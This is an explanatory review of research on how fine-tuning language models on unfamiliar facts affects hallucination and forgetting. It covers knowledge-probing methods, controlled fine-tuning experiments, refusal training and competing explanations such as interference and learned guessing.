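SliCK defines knowing as being able to say the answer. A model may also be able to recognise an answer that it almost never says. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by ranking. For each question they collect correct and incorrect answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and calculate

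K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities, including P(True), or from its internal activations. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to estimate from the activations whether an answer is correct. The model is said to have hidden knowledge if the probe achieves a higher K than every output-based score.

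The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1, and the reference answer was added if it wasn't among them. On average, the probe's K was 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the K of the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) always did better than the probability of generating the answer, which suggests that the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

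One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

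In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though 1,000 samples had not produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when the test also required that no sample gave a correct answer in any wording and that the model's probability of generating the reference answer was below 0.01. SliCK takes fewer samples at a lower temperature, so it would probably class most such facts as Unknown.

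The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, and its success doesn't mean that the model can use the information when it answers. When they used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

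Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about them in several ways, collecting eight answers each time. They used two definitions:

- **Encoded:** given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, the model usually supplies it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. One of the two is enough, and the model may not reason first.
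- **Known:** without the passage, the model usually answers each of four questions correctly. Two ask for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse, with different wordings.

A model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

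Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as "encoded" and four to count as "known". But Calderon and colleagues also found differences that the definitions don't explain. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from popular pages and 94.5 per cent of those from rarely visited ones. Among the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Reverse questions were harder for nearly all the models when they had to produce the answer, but no harder when they only had to recognise it among multiple choices.

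### Reaching an answer by reasoning

Calderon and colleagues found that when models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve stored facts, although it may also help it work out an answer from related ones.

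In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no intermediate steps. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, using 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions and 1,000 from a corrected version of SimpleQA. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one sampled answer was correct for every model on both datasets, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

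One experiment tested whether the content of a model's reasoning mattered by replacing it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence, and on EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the model gained something from the extra computation alone.

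The content of the model's reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for instance, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning and the right one after seeing facts about the earlier kings.

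Facts produced in this way can be false. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct in 71.1 per cent of cases where every fact in the reasoning was true, and in 32.2 per cent where at least one was false. Much of that difference could arise because hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. Among attempts at the same question, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

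### Which kind of knowledge matters for training data

For ordinary short answers, the test should check whether the base model can produce the fact directly, without a list of options or a chance to reason, because SFT trains the student to produce an answer rather than recognise one. A model that would pick Tromsø from a list but gives it a probability of 0.002 when writing has the same high loss on that token as a model that has never encountered Thorvald. The test question should also run in the same direction as the training prompt, since a model that can produce the venue where a band first played may not be able to name the band from the venue.

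If the target answer includes reasoning before the fact, the test should let the model reason too, because the student can use that reasoning when it produces the fact. A model that can reach a fact only by reasoning may still be unable to give it when a user wants a short answer.

Recognition and encoding matter because training might teach the model to retrieve a stored fact that it cannot currently access, but not a missing one. SliCK puts both kinds of fact in the Unknown category if the model never outputs the answer. None of these three studies of hidden knowledge, recall and reasoning fine-tuned a model on the inaccessible facts, so they do not show whether such training is harmless.

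Whether to count WeaklyKnown facts as known depends on which error is worse. Counting them as known keeps more examples but includes lucky guesses, while counting them as unknown discards some facts the model knows. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) instead uses three categories, according to whether the model answers correctly with all, some or none of its few-shot prompts. If it takes only greedy answers, facts that SliCK detects only by sampling become Unknown. The method also needs changes for longer answers. Becker and colleagues ask five questions about each claim and sample two answers to each question.

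### When a result expires

A result from any of these tests applies only to the model tested. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not otherwise answer fell from 85 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model, according to Calderon and colleagues. A developer who used the small model's results for the large one would discard many facts that the large model could state, while using the large model's results for the small one would mean training it on many facts it did not know.

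Models of similar ability still differ, though less. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with roughly equal ability and different pretraining data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own correct answers than the other's. Old results may therefore roughly indicate which questions are hard, but they can't replace a new test. Becker and colleagues accordingly released a separate version of their training data for each of their two base models.

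Further training also makes a result out of date, even if the model keeps its name. Additional pretraining can add facts, and fine-tuning can make the model lose facts or stop it from recalling them. A developer who trains in several stages would need to test the model again before each stage. The questions and reference answers can be reused, but the model has to answer them again, which takes 1.7 million runs for 10,000 facts at SliCK's full setting.

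## What unknown facts do to a model in controlled experiments

Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts with SliCK, then fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2-S, each on 6,142 questions, varying only the share of Unknown facts. The questions covered 12 Wikidata relations, such as where a person was born or which label represents a musician. Each relation made up the same proportion of every set, so a set with more Unknown facts did not also have more questions about birthplaces.

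These runs lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. By the end, the model answered every training question correctly, including the Unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after only 5 to 10 epochs. Ending a run at that peak is called early stopping.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model could know, but decided against it. Most new facts in fine-tuning data are about people or places the model already has some information about, so facts about invented people would not be typical. Giving a real person an invented birthplace might contradict a fact the model has already stored instead of adding a new one.

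### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The more Unknown facts a training set contained, the less accurate the model was on the test questions, however long it trained. The training sets were all the same size, so each Unknown example replaced a Known one. The lower accuracy may therefore have come from having fewer useful examples rather than from harm done by the Unknown ones.

To isolate the effect of the Unknown examples, Gekhman and colleagues removed them without replacement and retrained on the rest. With early stopping, models trained on the full and reduced sets had almost the same accuracy, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets were much less accurate than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap widened with the share of Unknown examples. Training for 50 epochs on the reduced sets lowered accuracy only slightly.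 The large drop in accuracy therefore required both unknown facts and enough training to learn them.

The model learned the Unknown examples far more slowly than the Known ones. When its accuracy on the development set peaked, it could answer most of the Known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, which would explain why they had done no harm by then. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

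### The cost of each learned fact

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs in a linear regression. An example counts as fitted when the model answers that training question correctly, and accuracy is the percentage of test questions it gets right:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples)

The coefficients are estimates based on measurements taken after every epoch on all the training sets. The formula accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

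For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 per cent, when the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Once the model has fitted everything, the formula subtracts another 4.15 and gives 36.4 per cent. The actual run with this mixture scored 43.0 per cent at early stopping and 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs. The formula is therefore more than 2 points too low at both stages, but its fall of 4.15 points is close to the actual fall of 4.2.

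The regression is weaker evidence than the deletion experiment. Within a run, the number of fitted Unknown examples rises with training time, so the regression alone cannot separate the effect of new facts from the effect of long training. Successive epochs of one run also resemble each other, so the high R² is based on fewer independent observations than it seems.

All these figures are accuracies, so Gekhman and colleagues had to argue that they reflect hallucination. The fine-tuned models got almost none of the Unknown test questions right, so any difference in accuracy between two of them must come mostly from facts the base model knew. The extra errors are therefore hallucinations in the narrow sense, provided the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The model in the half-and-half run met this condition because it answered every question. But because it never abstained, the experiment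 provides little evidence about Schulman's main worry, which can only be tested on a model that sometimes abstains.

### Damage to other kinds of question

Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven relations absent from the training data, including who founded a company and who wrote a book. They had set aside twelve but discarded five that were too similar to the trained ones. Place of death, for example, may draw on the same knowledge as place of birth. Accuracy on the seven fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. The regression for the seven also has smaller coefficients, +3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown, with an R² of 0.95.

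Learning where some unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Another possible explanation is that new facts damage old ones inside the network, including facts of a different kind.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, later used invented facts, which Gekhman and colleagues had avoided. They made up 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of these people and withheld the other 1,000. They therefore knew which people the model could have learned about and did not have to estimate this by sampling, though exposure did not guarantee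 recall. Half of the 2,000 supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test questions.

After three epochs of fine-tuning on known facts only, the model gave the right birth year for 54.9 per cent of the test people. It did so for only 25.2 per cent when all the birth years in the training set belonged to withheld people. Accuracy on death years changed little, from 65.0 to 61.8 per cent. Making any of the other three attributes unknown also caused a large loss on that attribute and small changes on the others. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions fell from 19.9 per cent to between 14.3 and 17.9 per cent.

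Part of the large loss may have occurred because the swap also removed all practice in recalling known birth years. Dang and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the new facts, but they found the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions. Accuracy there dropped by an average of 36.9 per cent on the affected relation, 3.3 per cent on the other trained relations and 6.9 per cent on a general test.

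They then varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. As long as the training set included some known facts of the same kind, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts dominated. Without those known facts, even a few unknown ones came with a severe loss of accuracy. The overall share of unknown facts can therefore mislead a developer. A training set might contain 95 per cent known facts and still include one kind of question, such as the birthplaces of botanists, for which the model knows none of the answers.

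The damage in this experiment appeared after three epochs, sooner than when Gekhman and colleagues found unknown facts harmless. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing the two experiments because the number of updates in an epoch depends on how many examples each update uses, which was 128 for Gekhman and colleagues and 32 for Dang and colleagues. In a separate test with continued pretraining on questions and answers, Dang and colleagues cut this number from 16 to 1, so the model made many more updates on the same data. Accuracy on known birth years fell from 56.0 to 1.9 per cent when the data included unknown ones, and from 65.5 to 41.9 per cent when it contained only known facts. The extra updates therefore did some damage on their own, but far less.

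### The most secure facts are not the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it is best to train only on facts the model always gets right. They trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples, and also on a set with the natural mixture of all four. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
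|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6 per cent. Its advantage over training on HighlyKnown facts came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost 10 points higher. Training on facts that the model recalls only some of the time seems to help it recall similar facts. The natural mixture did equally well at early stopping but lost more accuracy with further training.

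The loss is clearest in the row for Unknown facts, where accuracy on the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions falls from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. That is about 980 fewer correct answers to questions that the base model had answered correctly under every prompt. The model also gave about 440 fewer correct answers to MaybeKnown questions, and gained only about 200 on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions combined. This breakdown is much stronger evidence of hallucination in the narrow sense than the overall accuracy, which mixes all four categories.

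Fine-tuning on WeaklyKnown facts also lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, to 73.5 per cent, perhaps because the model had only guessed some of the WeaklyKnown facts by luck. A developer who trains for a long time has reason to be wary of them.

### Replication on open models

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model and acknowledged that others might behave differently. Sorting their full dataset had taken more than 15 million model runs, so repeating the study on several models would have required a lot of computation. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on three open models, using four relations and 8,000 facts from each of the HighlyKnown and Unknown categories. They tested the models on HighlyKnown facts kept out of training, which measures the loss of known facts directly instead of inferring it from overall accuracy.

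Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93 per cent accuracy on the held-out facts within the first one or two epochs, while it was learning the question format. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points, to 78 per cent, as it learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8 per cent. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, lost 11 to 12 points, falling to about 85 or 86 per cent, but stayed at 95 to 97 per cent without the Unknown facts.

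Including Unknown facts in the training set reduced accuracy more on facts the model knew less securely. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64 to 43 per cent.

On WeaklyKnown facts, by contrast, the model's accuracy started at about 15 to 17 per cent and stayed near 14 after training on the mixture, but dropped to 4 or 5 per cent after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts may make weakly known ones harder to recall. This result and the advantage of training on MaybeKnown facts in PaLM 2-S count against limiting a training set to the facts the model knows best.

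Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, in which facts appear within longer answers. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose from the base model's 82.1 per cent to a peak of 86.9, then fell to 79.5, which is 2.6 points below the base model. The 7.4-point fall from the peak equals 17 of the 229 test questions, and measuring from the highest of several readings tends to exaggerate it. They did not do a matching run with the unknown facts removed, so the result shows that accuracy on known facts can fall in realistic fine-tuning, but not that unknown facts caused the fall.

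### Multiple-choice questions and a larger model

In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models for three epochs on multiple-choice questions about medicine, history, engineering or law. One of the four was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the largest model in these studies. The researchers trained one version of each model on questions the base model had answered correctly and another on an equal number it had got wrong, with the correct answers supplied. Both versions also received general instruction data.

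The versions trained on known answers did better throughout. Their average lead was 11.3 points on new questions from the same source, 14.6 on exam questions in the same field and 10.2 on exam questions in other fields. (The paper's text gives 14.57 for the last figure, but its individual results average 10.2.) The 70-billion-parameter model had the smallest lead of the four models on all three tests, at 9.4, 9.1 and 5.5 points. But the lead did not shrink steadily with size, because among the Llama models it was widest at 13 billion parameters, not at 7 billion.

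Ren and colleagues then took the questions the base model had got wrong and trained versions of the model on its own wrong answers. These versions scored 5.3, 9.8 and 7.0 points higher on the three tests than versions trained on the correct answers to the same questions. Since the questions were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the difference.

The multiple-choice format allows another explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like strong support for keeping fine-tuning data within what the model already believes. The base model preferred a wrong option in every question of the unknown set, so a student could lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice. This habit would lower its score on a test where the first choice is often right. An open question such as "Where was Agnes Thorvald born?" has far more possible answers, so avoiding the first choice would help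 much less in training.

Ren and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for the unknown questions and added it to the prompts. In the three models they tried, average accuracy rose from 35.6 to 42.8 per cent. This fits Goldberg's view that the problem concerns answers the model has to supply from memory. It also fits the other explanation, because the model's first choice would usually be correct when the facts are in the prompt.

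### Longer answers

A paragraph, unlike a short answer, usually mixes known and unknown facts, so Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims inside each answer. They used Qwen 3 4B and the OASST1 conversations, and counted a claim as known if the base model consistently recalled it when asked in different ways. They made three training sets. One kept only known claims, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown claims. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, were not counted as either and stayed in all three sets.

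Every set had the same prompts and the same division into 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. After five epochs of training, each model wrote about the 500 entities in WildHalu and the 500 people in the biography test.

| Known share in training | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: supported share | WildHalu: FActScore | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported share | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: refusals |
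|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 86.1 | 97 | 51.8% | 69.9 | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 80.4 | 45 | 39.5% | 38.7 | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 79.5 | 22 | 39.1% | 38.4 | 4 |

Training on known claims alone gave the most accurate answers on both tests. Between 50 and 0 per cent, little changed except the number of refusals. A straight line like the one fitted to PaLM 2-S would put the middle model about halfway between the other two.

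The curve also bends the opposite way from Dang and colleagues' curve. In their experiment, most of the damage came when the last known facts were removed, whereas here most of it was already present at 50 per cent unknown facts. One study measured accuracy on known facts and the other measured the truth of freely written claims, so both results may well be right. Neither study supports a general rule about how much harm a given share of unknown facts will do.

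Refusals account for much of the FActScore gap on biographies, because FActScore here treats a refusal as fully correct. Without refusals, the average score per biography is about 47 for the model trained on known claims and 37 to 38 for the other two, so its lead shrinks from more than 30 points to about 10. Even that lead could partly reflect which people the model wrote about. It refused to write about 214 people, probably including many of the obscure ones, and a fair comparison would need all three models to write about the same people.

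The same 302 refusal examples had very different effects depending on the rest of the training data. They made up about 15 per cent of each training set, yet the model trained on known claims refused to write 43 per cent of the biographies, while the other two refused less than 3 per cent. It also had the best balance between refusing what it should and answering the rest on UnknownBench, which pairs answerable questions with ones about invented concepts or false premises. This may be because its training data were consistent. They contained answers made of claims the model could recall, and refusals where too few of those claims were left to form an answer. The other two sets also contained unknown claims stated as fact, so the model's lack of knowledge was no longer a reliable cue for refusing.

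This result is more direct evidence about guessing than the short-answer experiments, because these models could abstain and sometimes did. But it comes from one base model and one dataset, and Becker and colleagues did not control the number of claims per answer. Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so the sets containing more of them had shorter answers. Length and accuracy both differ more between the 100 and 50 per cent sets than between the 50 and 0 per cent sets, so length could have contributed to the differences in accuracy.

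Ordinary SFT on the original OASST1 answers gives another reason for caution. It produced supported shares of 76.6 per cent on WildHalu and 36.0 per cent on biographies, both lower than after training with no known claims. The model knew about 79 per cent of the knowledge-dependent claims in the original answers, so the results should have fallen between those of the 50 and 100 per cent conditions. The original data had more examples and longer answers, and lacked the 302 added refusals. Any of these differences could matter as much as the share of known claims.

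## Guessing or forgetting: competing explanations of the damage

After learning where some unfamiliar towns are, a model can start giving the wrong country for Milan. Schulman's argument about imitation explains why such a model would guess about places it has never encountered, but not why it would lose a fact it already had. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss.

One explanation is that the model learns the habit of guessing that Schulman warned of, and guesses even on questions whose answers it has stored. If so, the names of the unknown places shouldn't affect the damage.

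Another explanation is that a network has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. If so, the damage should spread across everything the model knows and grow with the number of new facts.

The remaining explanation is interference. If a network stores facts about similar entities in overlapping ways, learning a new fact disturbs the facts stored about similar entities. The damage should then depend on how closely the new entities resemble the old ones.

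A rough calculation makes a lack of capacity look like an unlikely cause of the damage. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimate that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6. At 2 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan and colleagues used has room for about 3 billion bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, and a random eight-digit hexadecimal code takes 32. A million facts that link such codes to countries therefore need at most 40 million bits, a little over 1 per cent of the model's capacity. Fine-tuning may use that capacity much less efficiently, so the calculation doesn't rule this explanation out.

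### Invented places with two kinds of name

Kaplan and colleagues tested the explanations by asking only which country a place is in, using two types of invented place. One type had realistic names made by recombining tokens from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other type had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random and kept the question wording and training settings the same.

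Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters learned between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts and was tested on real places that it had known securely and that were not in the training data. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on this test fell 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a failure to learn the identifiers doesn't explain the smaller drop.

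The type of answer made almost no difference. At a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented country names or random labels.

To get intermediate cases, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with fragments of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of these names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

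| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rises with similarity at every step, as expected if interference is the cause. Neither a uniform habit of guessing nor limited capacity would produce this pattern. But replacing tokens also makes a name look less like a name, so the series can't separate the effect of internal similarity from the effects of everything else that changes with appearance.

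During training, Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the representations of the real places moved in a middle layer, measured as one minus the cosine similarity to the starting point. This drift reached about 5 per cent for both types of name within the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed there for identifiers but rose to about 11 per cent for name-like places. When they used self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from an earlier version's outputs, drift stayed near 5 per cent for name-like places too, and most of the forgetting disappeared. Drift and forgetting are clearly correlated, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

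### How a new fact can overwrite an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simple mathematical model of memory. Each subject x has a vector k_x, each answer y has a vector u_y, and one matrix W holds all the facts. The score of an answer is

score(x, y) = u_y · (W k_x)

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject by

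change in score(old, y) = η × [ u_y · (u_new − ū) ] × [ k_new · k_old ]

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector of the new answer, and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for the new subject. The first bracket is the answer term, which sets how much each answer gains or loses. It shrinks as the model's probability for the new answer approaches 1. The second bracket is the overlap between the two subjects, which sets how much of the change reaches the old fact.

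This can happen with only two dimensions. Suppose Italy is (1, 0), Greece is (0, 1) and Milan is (1, 0), and W stores only the fact that Milan is in Italy. Milan then scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece.

We now train the model to place Bergadena in Greece. Suppose Bergadena's vector is (0.8, 0.6), so its overlap with Milan is 0.8. Bergadena therefore starts with a score of 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, and the model gives Italy a probability of 0.69. One step with η = 1 raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.69 and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount. Milan's scores change by 0.8 times as much, or 0.55, to 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, so the model now places both Bergadena and Milan in Greece.

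If the new place is an identifier with the vector (0.28, 0.96), its overlap with Milan is only 0.28. The same calculation gives a step of 0.57, of which 0.16 reaches Milan. Milan's scores become 0.84 and 0.16, so the model still places it in Italy.

With many new facts, the changes partly cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which an old fact becomes more likely to be lost as this ratio falls:

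m / ( η × √(S/d) )

The margin m is the right answer's lead over the runner-up, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the sum of the old subject's squared overlaps with the new ones. A fact with a small margin is easier to lose, which fits the larger losses Kaplan and colleagues found on MaybeKnown facts.

They offer the rule only as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, and the measured similarities show why it can't be more than that. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000 even if every overlap is perfect. Under the rule, the million identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the 10,000 name-like places caused a loss of 10.3.

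The last-layer similarities in the table may include a component that all text shares, and the overlap may be smaller in the layers that store the facts. But for the rule to hold, the typical overlap for identifiers would have to be less than a tenth of that for name-like places. The derivation also assumes that subject vectors stay fixed, but they moved in the drift measurements. It assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but thousands of the invented places share a country. These problems make the model weaker evidence for interference than the experiment is.

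### What a model says when it does not know

The best evidence for a learned habit concerns a different kind of question. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) starts from how a model can lower its loss on training examples it knows nothing about. The model can't quickly learn the right answer to each one, but it can learn which answers are common among them.

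In a training set, half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions might have the answer B and the other half C. A model that ignores the questions and gives each of these two letters a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If it spreads its probability evenly over all four letters, its loss is about 1.39. Kang and colleagues call the prediction with the lowest loss among those that ignore the question a "blind guess". They hypothesize that a model learns this guess from unfamiliar training examples and later gives it in response to other unfamiliar questions.

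They tested this on Llama 2 7B, using questions from MMLU. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 0.70. Half of the training examples were familiar and half were not. In one training set, the target answers were spread evenly over A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar examples. In the other, the target answers for the unfamiliar examples were half B and half C.

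Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread targets moved towards 25 per cent for each letter, while the model trained on skewed targets moved towards 50 per cent each for B and C, whatever the right answer was.

Kang and colleagues repeated the test on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. They trained three models, which differed only in where "I don't know" replaced the true answer:

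- With true answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it abstained more and more instead, and still answered most familiar questions correctly.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, its rate of abstention did not depend on whether it knew the answer.

The random placement gives the result that the loss calculation predicts for a writer who can't see what the student knows.

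Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. On MMLU, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four letters would lose 1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

These experiments show that the targets of unfamiliar examples control how a model answers unfamiliar questions. They don't show that including such examples makes it guess more often, because Kang and colleagues did not train a version without them. Becker and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their work on longer answers, where the model trained only on known claims declined far more biography requests than the other models did.

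### Whether the two results conflict

Kaplan and colleagues count only facts that the model used to get right. Kang and colleagues find blind guessing on questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place, and their models continued to do well on familiar ones. A habit of guessing on unfamiliar questions would therefore barely affect the results of the experiment with invented places.

For example, suppose a model knows which countries 100 places are in and has never encountered another 100 places. Before training on identifiers, it names the right country for all the known places and abstains on 40 of the unfamiliar ones. Afterwards, it gets 97 of the known places right and names a country for every unfamiliar one. By Kaplan and colleagues' measure, it has lost 3 facts. It may also be making nearly 40 more false statements, which the measure leaves out.

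So their experiment is strong evidence that a uniform habit is not the main cause of lost facts, at least for this model and type of question. It provides little evidence about the original worry, that unknown facts teach a model to guess about things it never knew.

A more selective guessing habit could explain some of the lost facts. The model might learn to pick an arbitrary country for any place whose name begins with "Loc_" while still recalling the countries of places with ordinary-looking names. Training on places with ordinary-looking names would give it no such cue, so the guessing could spread to real cities. The "I don't know" experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to treat two groups of questions differently.

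The errors might help to distinguish a habit of guessing from interference. If interference is the cause, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the invented places whose representations are most like Milan's. A model that has learned to guess would more likely name countries that are common in the training data. For now, interference is the better-supported explanation for errors on known facts, and a learned habit of guessing is the better-supported one for errors on unknown facts. Both could occur in the same training run.

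### Losing a fact or failing to look it up

A model can also fail to use a fact that it still stores. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that training on poorly stored facts teaches a model to pay less attention to the subject of a question. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, the model can often do well by ignoring the name and answering "actor". If training rewards this shortcut, the model may also use it for people whose occupations it knows.

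They prove that this can happen in a single-layer transformer. The model divides its attention between the subject and a token that marks the type of question. A training step shifts attention towards whichever contributes more to predicting the answer. This is usually the subject for a well-stored fact, but it can be the question type for a poorly stored one. Because all questions of the same type share that token, a training step on a question about one obscure person also reduces attention to everyone else's name in questions of that type.

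Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 7B, using only questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They split these by the popularity of the subject, so that both halves had the same question types and answers. They then trained a model on each half and tested it on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5 per cent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 per cent after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the names in the questions, as the theory predicts.

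Popularity is only a proxy for how well a model stores a fact, so Ghosal and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic facts. Every fact appeared in pretraining, and the models could recall all of them in the original format. Fine-tuning on rarely seen facts still gave worse results than fine-tuning on common ones, and longer pretraining narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning on an answer can therefore harm a model even if the answer's facts were in the pretraining text.

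This explanation combines habit with forgetting, since the model learns a way of answering that bypasses facts it has. The simplest version conflicts with the result for random identifiers. An identifier doesn't help predict a country, so training on a million of them should have turned attention away from real place names too. A deeper network might avoid this by adjusting its attention according to the form of the name.

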